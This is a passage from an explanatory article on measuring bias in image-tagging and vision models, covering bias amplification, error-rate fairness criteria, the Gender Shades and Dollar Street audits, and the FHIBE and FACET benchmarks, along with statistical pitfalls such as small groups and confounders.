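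A second experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers introduced the bias themselves. They took equal numbers of images of men and women with and without sinks, then altered a single pixel to link sinks with men. As they strengthened the link, the group-to-tag DPA rose from 0.08 to 0.14 and the multi-attribute measure rose from 0.26 to 0.30, while leakage and the directional measure stayed at zero.

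A less obvious weakness of DPA is that it can suggest strong amplification even when the tagger treats men and women identically. Suppose the tagger in the medical example stopped applying "doctor" to anyone. The directional measure would be −0.083, correctly showing that the gap had disappeared. But an attacker could predict the tagger's output perfectly, since the answer would always be "no". With accuracy as the measure of performance, M would be 100%, D would be 52% after the adjustment, and DPA would be 0.32.

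Tokas and colleagues recognize a version of this problem and recommend the directional measure for data such as hiring records, where most people of both sexes are rejected and equal numbers of every outcome would be unrealistic. Most image tags are similar, because any one tag is absent from most photographs. DPA also gives only a total for all the tags, so it can't identify "cooking" as the problem.

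### Whether training data are the right baseline

A tagger that made no errors on the medical photographs would score zero on the 2017 and directional measures, even though it would still apply "doctor" to men more often. Hall and colleagues warn that a model with a zero score can still make biased predictions, because the score means only that the model hasn't added to the bias in the data.

Measuring amplification is a bad test of fairness for some tasks, because a model that only reproduces the bias in its training labels shows no amplification. Wang and Russakovsky applied their amplification measure to COMPAS's predictions of reoffending. They found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold, but a large racial gap in how often the software wrongly classed people as high risk. The training labels in such systems come from arrest records, which reflect past policing, so matching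 them doesn't show that a system is fair.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Its tag-to-group amplification was 0.137 when measured against an equal split between "he" and "she", but −0.125 when the same answers were measured against US employment statistics.

The best argument for the measure is that it isolates what the algorithm adds to the patterns in its training data. A developer who finds a gap of 26.7 points needs to know whether to change the model or the data, and comparing tagging rates alone can't show which. Unlike demographic parity, the measure also doesn't reward errors, because a perfectly accurate tagger amplifies nothing. This advantage is smaller for real taggers, since Leino and colleagues showed that an imperfect model may have to lose some accuracy to stop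 amplifying. Wang and Russakovsky add that errors that follow an existing stereotype can do more harm than others. Wrongly tagging a woman as cooking, for example, can do more harm than wrongly tagging a man, because of the history behind the stereotype.

This defence works best when a tag has a factual answer, as "doctor" does, and is weaker when the tag depends on what people find worth mentioning. The people who labelled the training photographs might, for example, have tended to record women's hair and men's jobs, as Google's tagger did with members of Congress. Their labels could all be true, and a tagger that copied this habit exactly would show no amplification.

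## Comparing error rates between groups

Performance tests assume that a tagger should work equally well for every group. But "working well" can be defined in several ways, and the tagger in the medical example does better on men by some definitions and better on women by others.

### Four ways to count mistakes

| Measure | Question it answers | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all the group's photographs does the tagger get right? | 340/400 = 85% | 520/600 = 86.7% |
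| True positive rate | What share of the doctors get the tag? | 150/200 = 75% | 360/400 = 90% |
| False positive rate | What share of the people who aren't doctors get the tag anyway? | 10/200 = 5% | 40/200 = 20% |
| Precision | What share of the people with the tag are doctors? | 150/160 = 93.8% | 360/400 = 90% |

The tagger is almost equally accurate for women and men, but it makes different kinds of mistakes. In 50 of its 60 mistakes on women, it failed to tag a doctor. In half of its 80 mistakes on men, it tagged someone who wasn't a doctor.

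Which rate matters most depends on how people use the tag. If a hospital uses the tags to find pictures of its doctors, the true positive rate for women determines what share of its female doctors the search misses. If someone searches for "doctor" and clicks on a picture of a woman, precision determines how likely she is to be a doctor. For an insulting tag, the false positive rate matters most. The tests that counted crime labels on faces in effect measured a false positive rate, because no face deserved the label.

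Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined two conditions that many later studies use. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in each group:

P(tag | deserves it, group x₁) = P(tag | deserves it, group x₂)

Equalized odds requires groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The medical tagger fails both conditions, with a gap of 15 percentage points in each rate.

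A tagger that makes no errors can fail demographic parity, but it always meets these conditions because it finds every doctor in both groups and wrongly tags nobody.

Hardt and colleagues framed equal opportunity around outcomes that people want, such as getting a loan, but many image tags aren't outcomes people want. If the tag "hairstyle" is correct for everyone with visible hair, Google's tagger had a far higher true positive rate for women than for men on the Congress portraits. The complaint was about how the tagger described the women, but a naive reading of these rates would be that it served the men badly.

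### Why the rates can't all be equal

The best-known dispute about these rates concerns COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. ProPublica found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, meaning that precision was equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two claims could both be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when the shares differ like this, equal precision means that the error rates must differ in some way.

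The proof is one equation. If p is the share of a group that deserves the tag, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

For women in the medical example, p is 0.5, so the false positive rate is 1 × 0.067 × 0.75 = 5%. For men, p is 0.667, so the rate is 2 × 0.111 × 0.9 = 20%. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different values of p, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates have to differ.

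Suppose the developer leaves the results for men alone and tries to bring the women's into line with them:

| | Doctors tagged | Others tagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 360 | 40 | 90% | 20% | 90% | 86.7% |
| Women, original tagger | 150 | 10 | 75% | 5% | 93.8% | 85% |
| Women, matching the men's precision | 180 | 20 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
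| Women, matching the men's false positive rate | 180 | 40 | 90% | 20% | 81.8% | 85% |

The last row meets equalized odds, but a woman tagged as a doctor is now less likely to be one than a man with the same tag. Accuracy for women stays the same because the tagger correctly tags 30 more doctors but also wrongly tags 30 more women who aren't doctors, so measuring accuracy alone would miss the change.

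A tagger could avoid this conflict by never applying "doctor" wrongly. Its precision would be 100% and its false positive rate zero in both groups, and it could miss the same share of doctors in each. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed this loophole with a result about scores. They set three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group. Of the women with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% are doctors, and the same goes for men.
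- Doctors have the same average score in both groups.
- People who aren't doctors have the same average score in both groups.

These conditions can all hold only if the scores predict perfectly or the groups contain the same share of doctors. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its share of doctors, which is 0.5 for women and 0.667 for men. If doctors average 0.8 in both groups, people who aren't doctors must average 0.2 among women and 0.4 among men to produce those overall averages.

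Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal shares. So the conflict is mild for a tag that applies to the groups about equally often, and severe for one such as "nurse" if most of the nurses in the pictures are women.

An auditor can avoid the conflict by choosing test photographs in which half of each group are doctors, but it will return when the tagger is used if the real share of doctors differs between groups. The choice of photographs also changes precision. If only 300 of the 600 men were doctors and the tagger's true and false positive rates stayed the same, precision for men would fall from 90% to 81.8%. This makes it harder to apply precision measured in a test to real use.

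### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the audit that did most to draw attention to error rates by group, tested three commercial services that labelled faces either "male" or "female". Existing test sets contained few people with dark skin. In IJB-A, a US government set, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist gave the final Fitzpatrick skin types. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, and took gender from names, titles and appearance. They tested the services in April and May 2017:

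| Share misclassified | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Comparing error rates by gender alone or by skin type alone would have understated the disparity. Microsoft's error rate was 8.1 percentage points higher for women than for men, and 12.2 points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people, but it was 20.8 points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the dataset but accounted for at least 61% of each service's errors.

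The paper presents these error rates as one minus "positive predictive value", or precision. But they combine to give the overall error rates only if each is the share of a group that was misclassified, so they are one minus the true positive rate. The figures in the paper's "true positive rate" rows are consistent with precision, so the two labels seem to have been swapped, though this doesn't affect the finding.

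The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South Africans, whose pictures were consistently good and included both lighter and darker skin. Among them, Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. The researchers still didn't conclude that skin colour itself was the cause, since it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

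*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit hadn't covered, had much higher error rates for darker women, at 31.4% and 22.5% respectively. This suggests that naming companies had some effect, though nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos on these photographs before.

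The confidence threshold also affected the measured error rate. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, but it counted only answers with more than 99% confidence. The re-audit counted every answer the service gave and found an error rate of about 17%.

These are historical figures, and IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020. Recent general-purpose models are much better at telling men's faces from women's. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) introduces NH-Fair, a benchmark built from seven image datasets. On its gender classification dataset, four large open models classified between 96.8% and 97.3% of faces correctly, and accuracy differed by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points between white people and everyone else. Averaging everyone else together could hide a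 larger gap for some of the people in that group.

The models did worse on other tasks in the benchmark, and larger ones weren't reliably fairer. As LLaVA-1.6 grew from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, its average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.8%, but its average gap also rose, from 3.9 to 7.3 points. Gemma 3's gap, however, shrank from 10.5 points in the smallest version to 3.2 in the largest. Tan and colleagues conclude that switching to a different family of models usually improves fairness more than choosing a bigger version of the same one.

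### Household objects around the world

Error rates can also differ between groups when there are no people in the picture. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested the taggers sold by Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and a sixth model trained on public data, on Dollar Street. This is a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries, with each household's monthly income. An answer counted as correct if a human annotator thought any of the first five tags matched the item's label.

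All six systems did worse on poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Microsoft's tagger labelled soap in a home in Nepal "food", "cheese" and "bread".

DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes. ImageNet, COCO and Open Images contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. The datasets' creators mostly found pictures by searching in English. An English search for "wedding" returns different-looking weddings from the same search in Hindi, so a tagger may learn only some of the things a word covers.

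Part of the gap comes from the labels. Dollar Street's photographers sometimes labelled things by what the household used them for, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home could be a pot for keeping food cool. A tagger that correctly called it a pot could be marked wrong. The annotators who judged the answers all lived in the United States, but DeVries and colleagues thought this had little effect.

*Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied how often this happens. The researchers used software to name the object in each picture and compared the name with Dollar Street's label. On average, 38% of the images for a label showed something else, such as a straw mat labelled "bed" or charcoal labelled "toothpaste". Some of these mismatches may be mistakes by the software, which could itself be worse at recognizing objects in poor homes. They then replaced the labels with descriptions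 of what each object is for, such as "object that provides a place to sleep". This narrowed CLIP's gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points without changing the model.

Vision models still make more errors on images from poorer households. Meta AI (2022) proposed three fairness indicators for these models, one of which was performance across places and populations, and developers now often report results on Dollar Street. In one comparison, *SigLIP 2* (2025) raised accuracy from its predecessor's 52.1% to 55.2%, but reduced the difference between income groups only slightly. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), error rates ranged from 67% to 71% for households with incomes of up to $200 a month and from 34% to 41% for those with more than $1,998.

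That gap can't be compared with the much narrower one from 2019, because the older study accepted any of five tags and had people judge them, while the newer tests match the model's answer against a fixed label. *STAMP* (2026) gives the clearest evidence on the trend, having compared many models on 1,600 of the images. Better models were more accurate for every income group, but gained more points on richer homes than poorer ones.

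### From many groups to one number

With two groups, an auditor can report a single gap. With four groups or fifty, somebody has to decide how to summarize them. Common choices are the best group's accuracy minus the worst group's, the ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest, the accuracy of the worst-served group, and the spread of all the groups around their average. Applied to the four groups in the 2017 test of gender classifiers, these summaries disagree:

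| Summary | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 20.8 points | 33.8 points | 34.4 points |
| Worst group's accuracy | 79.2% | 65.5% | 65.3% |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 8.2 points | 14.0 points | 12.9 points |
| Highest error rate divided by lowest | Infinite | 49 | 116 |

Microsoft looks best in the first three rows. It looks worst in the last because it made no errors on lighter men, and dividing by zero gives infinity. IBM does worse than Face++ on best minus worst but better on spread. Face++ did well on three groups and very badly on one, while IBM's errors increased more gradually from group to group.

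NH-Fair contains a starker reversal. In one test, models had to judge whether the face of a person in a photograph was visible:

| Model | Worse-served gender | Better-served gender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 58.0% | 58.7% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 63.8% | 69.8% | 6.0 points |

LLaVA has a much smaller gap in error rates between men and women than Qwen, but Qwen is more accurate for both groups. Choosing LLaVA for its smaller gap would therefore mean more errors for both men and women.

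Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, use the largest gap between any two groups. This has the advantage that a small group can't disappear into an average. But adding a group can only leave the largest gap unchanged or increase it, so a study with seven racial categories will tend to report bigger gaps than one with two, even for the same model. (Small groups also have noisier error rates, which pushes the figure up further.)

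Ali and colleagues criticize an earlier study of image search for using an average in which opposite biases cancel out. For example, a search for "home-maker" that returns mostly women can offset a search for "technician" that returns mostly men.

### Subjective and objective tags

Demographic parity and equal opportunity usually conflict when groups differ, so an auditor needs a way to choose between them. Ali and colleagues propose a rule for tags about people. A tag is objective if people from different backgrounds would agree on who deserves it, as with "wearing glasses", and subjective if they would disagree, as with "criminal" against "innocent person". Groups should have equal true positive rates for objective tags (equal opportunity) and should receive subjective tags at equal rates (demographic parity).

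The rule explains much of the evidence on taggers. A true positive rate for "genius" would mean little, because nobody can say which faces deserve the tag. If two groups wear neckties at different rates, a tagger could apply "necktie" to both equally often only by making errors.

The tag "doctor" is harder to classify. Whether someone is a doctor is a fact, but Ali and colleagues require equal tagging rates for "doctor" against "nurse" when a dataset doesn't record people's jobs. In practice, then, the rule depends on what the auditor knows as well as on the tag. An auditor with the hospital's records would measure a 15-point gap in the medical tagger's true positive rate, while one without them would measure a 26.7-point gap in its tagging rate.

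True positive rates also don't count wrong tags. Ali and colleagues partly address this by also asking for good performance in each group on standard measures, but they don't require equal false positive rates.

A label can be wrong even when annotators agree on it. Annotators in one country might all agree that a clay pot isn't a refrigerator, while the family who own it would say it is. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that a group of annotators can consistently choose labels that other people would dispute. An error rate measured against such labels partly reflects how much each group's life differs from the annotators' lives.

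### Closing a gap by making things worse

Even with perfect ground truth, a developer can satisfy these conditions without helping anyone. The medical tagger would meet equal opportunity if it stopped tagging 60 of the male doctors it now tags correctly. Its true positive rate would then be 75% for both men and women, but no woman would be better off. If it never applied "doctor", it would also meet equalized odds.

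A model can score well on equalized odds and still be inaccurate. In NH-Fair's test of whether a person has wavy hair, LLaVA-1.6 34B scored 97.4 out of 100 on equalized odds, the highest of the ten models and methods compared. But it answered this yes-or-no question correctly only 44.8% of the time, which is worse than chance. It probably gave nearly the same answer to everyone, which would make its error rates similar across groups.

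Hardt and colleagues described a way to reach equalized odds without retraining, by changing some of the model's answers according to the person's group. If the developer of the medical tagger has only the tags, the most accurate version of this correction removes "doctor" from a random 13% of the men who have it and adds it to a random 13% of the women who don't. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 78.3% and a false positive rate of 17.4%, but accuracy falls from 85% to 80.4% for women and from 86.7% to 79.7% for men. With access to the model's scores, the developer could instead set separate thresholds for men and women, which would usually reduce accuracy less. Both methods require knowing or guessing the gender of everyone who is tagged.

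Tan and colleagues therefore add a condition that no group may do worse than it would under an ordinary, carefully tuned model. They used this standard to compare methods for reducing bias on their seven datasets, six of people and one of birds. Two of the methods show how much the condition matters. RandAugment makes random changes to the training images and wasn't designed for fairness, while GapReg penalizes a model during training for differences between groups.

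| Result compared with the ordinary model | RandAugment | GapReg |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller performance gap between groups | 2 of 7 datasets | 5 of 7 datasets |
| Both groups better off | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Both groups worse off | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

GapReg produces a smaller gap between groups, but models trained with RandAugment serve people better. How well the models serve people is the better comparison for someone who relies on alt text, since a blind woman gains nothing when the descriptions of men get worse.

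The argument against equalizing error rates by making a tagger worse for one group is weaker when the concern is how a group appears to others. If a tagger misses a quarter of the female doctors and a tenth of the male ones, people who browse its results will see doctors as more male than they are. Missing a quarter of both would remove that distortion but would make the tagger less accurate.

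## When a measured gap misleads

The medical tagger found 75% of the female doctors and 90% of the male ones. That 15-point gap comes from one set of photographs, and it could be different in another set. The women's photographs might have been unusually hard to tag by chance, or they might differ systematically from the men's, for example because they were taken in worse light. More photographs would fix the first problem but not the second.

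### Chance and small groups

Auditors usually describe the effect of chance with a 95% interval, a range built so that it will contain the true gap in 95% of samples. For two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ images, the interval is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With 200 female and 400 male doctors, the standard error is 3.4 points, so the confidence interval runs from about 8 to 22 points. The tagger almost certainly finds a smaller share of the female doctors, but the true gap could be little more than half the measured one. With a tenth as many doctors and the same rates, the interval would run from −6 to 36 points. The tagger's gap in overall accuracy was only 1.7 points, with an interval from −3 to 6, so even the full 1,000 photographs are too few to show which gender it tags more accurately.

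Chance tends to produce larger gaps when more groups are compared. Suppose a tagger is exactly 90% accurate for each of 20 groups, and an auditor tests it on nine images of each. Each group has a 39% chance of scoring 100%, so the best of the 20 almost certainly will. The worst will typically have about three errors. On average, the gap between best and worst will be 31 points, although the true gap is zero. The average gap would be about 10 points with only two groups of nine images, and about 4 points with 20 groups of 900.

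In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested six ways of summarizing differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups, the ratio between them, and the variance. They divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups. All six summaries came out too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. An audit could therefore report more unfairness by language than by age only because it covered more languages than age groups.

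The variance is the easiest of the six to correct, because its error has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups' rates

In the example with 20 groups of nine, each squared standard error is 0.9 × 0.1/9 = 0.01. The auditor should expect a measured variance of 0.01, equivalent to a standard deviation of 10 points, and subtracting 0.01 brings it back to zero. In practice the auditor has to estimate the standard errors from the same few images. A group with nine correct answers would get an estimated error of zero, so the simplest version of the correction removes slightly too little. (Dividing by 8 instead of 9 fixes this.)

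An interval for the corrected variance needs a second correction. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws new samples from the existing images, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. Each new sample adds its own chance variation to what was already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract almost twice as much. They checked the method on 100 simulated groups of 50 people, counting how often a 95% interval contained the true variance:

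| True performance | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every group | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Different between groups | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

They then applied it to a model that predicts income from US census records. Without correction, the intervals excluded zero, which suggested that the true positive rate differed between racial groups and between age groups. This result was close to inevitable, since an uncorrected variance is positive unless every group has exactly the same rate. With both corrections, the intervals included zero, so the data couldn't rule out that the model was fair, though this doesn't prove that it was. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people.

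Comparing every group with every other produces false alarms, just as testing hundreds of tags does. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. Twenty groups make 190 pairs, so the gap between any two groups has to be significant at the 0.026% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but gaps between tiny groups almost never pass. If two groups have nine images each, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, reaches that level only if the tagger gets all nine right for one group and all nine wrong for the other. Finding no significant difference between such groups is very weak evidence that the tagger treats them alike.

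Some auditors leave small groups out. Lum and colleagues object that this can further marginalize people who are already marginalized, because nobody then checks how the model treats them.

### FHIBE

Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025 to provide better test images. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes the benchmark's 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Everyone pictured gave informed consent and was paid, and they can withdraw their images later and keep the payment.

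Besides their pronouns, age and ancestry, participants reported their skin tone and details such as their hairstyle and what they were doing. Annotators outlined each person and marked up to 33 body points, called keypoints, such as the nose, elbows and heels. Xiang and colleagues kept 10,318 of the 28,703 images they collected. They spent nearly $308,500 on collection and about $450,000 on fixed costs such as legal services and quality checks.

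FHIBE is diverse but far from balanced. Africa supplied 44.7% of the images and Europe 4.4%. Hutiri and Hoag explain that the plan was to collect about as many images for each of 50 groups, but that older people and people with lighter skin remained under-represented. Vendors offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, which may have encouraged people to submit pictures of others. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images, which were more likely to show older or lighter-skinned people.

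Combining age group, pronouns, skin tone and detailed ancestry gives 1,234 groups, with between 1 and 1,129 images each and a median of 9. Since one participant could submit up to ten images, all nine images in a median-sized group might show the same person. Without ancestry there are 92 groups, with a median of 42 images. Comparing every pair of the 1,234 groups would take about 760,000 tests. After a Bonferroni correction for that many tests, the difference between two groups of nine images would not be significant even if a model got every image right in one and every image wrong in the other. Researchers can use the dataset to see that a group exists and look at its pictures, but they can't get a reliable error rate for most of the finest groups.

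Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight tasks. Two were face reconstruction and face super-resolution, which makes a blurred face sharper. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* gives scores, from 0 to 1, for most of the others:

| Task | Pattern on FHIBE | Feature linked to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Locating body points | Almost none by pronoun, age or skin tone (0.98 to 1.00) | – |
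| Outlining people | One model scored 0.96 for the darkest skin and 0.93 for the lightest | – |
| Detecting people | Better for darker skin | Number of visible keypoints |
| Detecting faces | One model scored 0.81 for "she" and 0.79 for "he" | No visible hair |
| Labelling parts of a face | 0.83 at ages 18 to 29, 0.79 at 60 and over | Grey or white facial hair |
| Checking whether two faces match | Less accurate for "she" | More varied hairstyles |

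Across tasks, Xiang and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry were more often in the best-served groups. People over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often in the worst-served groups. There were many exceptions. Of two face detectors, one did worst on men of African ancestry with fairly light skin, while the other did best on women with the same ancestry and skin type.

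The largest gaps were between groups defined by several attributes, and combining skin tone with ancestry produced much larger gaps than using either alone. This is partly because dividing people into more, smaller groups tends to increase the largest gap. Xiang and colleagues limited the effect of chance by using only groups of at least ten people and applying a Bonferroni correction. But for each attribute they reported the largest gap that passed these checks, and the largest of many noisy gaps tends to be an overestimate.

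They also tested two general models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures. Given a choice of descriptions, CLIP picked a gender-neutral one for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. It often got gender wrong for people whose hair didn't fit the stereotype, such as long-haired men. It also associated people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes, and people of African or Asian ancestry with rural ones.

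BLIP-2 sometimes gave "because she is a woman" as the reason a person was likeable. When asked for a person's occupation, it gave ordinary answers such as "teacher" but also "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief", which followed stereotypes about gender and ancestry. When asked what crime someone had committed, it gave toxic answers more often about men, people with darker skin and people of African or Asian ancestry. CLIP's rural associations are harder to interpret than these answers, because people of different ancestries may really have been photographed in different places. CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023, so neither result describes the best models of 2026.

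### Two datasets with opposite gaps

FHIBE's most instructive result is about person detection, in which a model draws a box around each person. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the one an annotator drew. Average recall is the share of people a model finds, averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

An earlier benchmark, Meta's FACET, has 32,000 images showing 50,000 people, whose skin tones annotators judged on the Monk scale. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) reports that a detector called Faster R-CNN had an average recall of 75.5% for the lightest tone and 72.6% for the darkest. The gap was 1.9 points when the detector's box needed only 50% overlap with the annotated box to count, and 4.6 points when it needed 75%. The detector found nearly everyone, but it placed boxes less precisely around people with darker skin.

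Xiang and colleagues ran four detectors on both datasets, with these average recalls:

| Detector | FACET, lightest | FACET, darkest | FHIBE, lightest | FHIBE, darkest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 83% | 81% | 94% | 97% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81% | 79% | 88% | 92% |
| Deformable DETR | 85% | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| DDOD | 82% | 81% | 88% | 93% |

Every detector did better on lighter skin in FACET and on darker skin in FHIBE. The detectors were the same, so the reversal must come from differences in the datasets' photographs, skin tone labels or both.

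A confounder is a feature that affects the model's performance and is more common in one group's photographs than in another's. Suppose a detector finds 95% of people whose whole body is visible and 75% of people who are partly hidden, whatever their skin tone. In one dataset, 90% of the darker-skinned people and 70% of the lighter-skinned people are fully visible. The detector will find 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93% of the first group and 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 75% = 89% of the second. If the proportions are swapped in another dataset, the 4-point gap will reverse. A larger sample would make the estimate of each gap more precise, but it wouldn't remove the effect of visibility.

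Something like this seems to have happened in FHIBE. Faster R-CNN detected people more easily when more of their keypoints were visible. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at images with many visible keypoints, they found no statistically significant difference between skin tones. They conclude that most of the disparity comes from people whose bodies are partly hidden.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence has two weak points. A subset has fewer images than the whole, so a gap can lose statistical significance without getting smaller. The analysis also covers FHIBE, not FACET, so it doesn't show why FACET's gap ran the other way.

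FACET allows a similar check with hair type. Gustafson and colleagues compared average recall for the three lightest skin tones and the three darkest. Among people with straight, wavy or curly hair, the two groups differed by half a point or less. Recall was higher for lighter skin by 3.3 points among people with coily hair and by 6.6 points among bald people. So differences in hair type can't account for the whole gap. However, some of these groups may be small, and the figures have no uncertainty intervals.

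### How to look for a confounder

Xiang and colleagues used a form of regression to predict a model's score on each image from FHIBE's annotations, such as pose, camera distance, visible hair and the number of visible keypoints.

They began with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree splits the images repeatedly with simple questions, such as whether more than 20 keypoints are visible, so that images in the same branch have similar scores. The most important features are those whose splits best separate high scores from low ones. The researchers usually kept the top six and fitted a single tree to them, to see whether performance rose or fell as each feature increased. They used 5,000 bootstrap samples to estimate the uncertainty. As with keypoints, they could then compare groups within images that shared a feature.

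For some tasks they also used association rule mining, which searches for combinations of features that often occur with low scores. They used it to link the poor results for older faces to grey and white facial hair.

Both methods find features that predict errors, but those features may not cause them. If people usually hug indoors, a random forest may rank hugging as important when the errors are caused by dim rooms. Both methods can also only use features that someone has annotated. FHIBE's annotations are unusually detailed, but if older participants tended to have older phones and nobody had recorded the camera model, a difference between cameras could look like a difference between ages.

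### When adjusting hides a disparity

The raw gap measures how much better a model works for one group than another in the photographs as they are. The adjusted gap is narrower because it compares only similar images, which shows whether the model treats people differently when their pictures are alike in the chosen respect.

Adjusting for a feature is most convincing when the feature is an accident of how the test set was assembled. If FHIBE's lighter-skinned participants happened to submit more pictures of themselves hugging someone, we can't infer from that whom a detector will miss in the street. A developer who responded to FHIBE's raw gap by training the model to favour lighter skin would be correcting for a difference in poses.

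It is much less convincing when the feature belongs to the group's ordinary appearance. A face-labelling model might do equally well on young and old men whose beards are the same colour. But if it does worse on grey beards, it will still fail older men more often, because most men with grey beards are older. The same goes for the face detector that did worse on bald heads. Xiang and colleagues found that men in FHIBE with no visible hair were often bald, while women with no visible hair usually wore close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear. Baldness partly explains why the detector did worse on men and gives its developer something to fix, but the detector still does worse on bald men.

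It isn't always clear whether an audit should adjust for a feature such as lighting. FACET's annotators recorded whether each person was overexposed, underexposed, dimly lit or well lit, and *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a study of confounding in object detection, uses those labels together with skin tone. Adjusting for lighting can make sense because a person in a dim photograph may look darker to an annotator and also be harder to detect, which would create a skin tone gap even if the detector worked equally well for everyone. But if a camera's automatic exposure suits lighter skin, people with darker skin will be underexposed more often. Adjusting for exposure would then remove part of the disadvantage the audit was meant to find.

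Even the number of visible keypoints could have this problem. Annotators decided which keypoints were visible, and they might find an elbow harder to see on dark skin in poor light. An auditor can guard against such mistakes by reporting both gaps and saying what the adjustment assumes. If the feature will be just as unevenly distributed where the model is used, the raw gap better predicts how people will fare. If it will be evenly distributed there, the adjusted gap is the better predictor.

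### Disagreement between measures

Even with ideal photographs, different measures can disagree about the same model, as accuracy and true positive rates did for the medical tagger. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes an index of how much they disagree. For each pair of measures, the index averages the differences in each group's score, rescaled from 0 to 1, and in its rank. Zero means perfect agreement. Alsayed tested two systems that judge whether two photographs show the same face. The index was 1.10 to 1.14 for FaceNet and 0.99 to 1.05 for ArcFace, and Alsayed concluded that the measures substantially disagreed.

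The study is weak evidence for that. In its table of four groups, accuracy falls from 90% in the first to 83% in the last, while false positives rise from 5% to 10% and false negatives from 3% to 6%. All three measures put the groups in the same order. But the published formula doesn't account for high accuracy being good and high error rates being bad. It gives 0.91 for the table as printed, but 0.02 after converting accuracy into an error rate. The table can't be entirely right either, since error rates of 5% and 3% in the first group would mean an accuracy between 95% and 97%, not 90%.

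Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, from A to F, G to L and so on, and still reported accuracy gaps of about 7 to 17 points. An auditor can use meaningless groups like these to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce. If an auditor repeatedly shuffled the gender labels of the 600 doctors in the medical example, the gap in true positive rates would exceed 6 points only about one time in 20. The real gap is 15 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

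### Training the same model again

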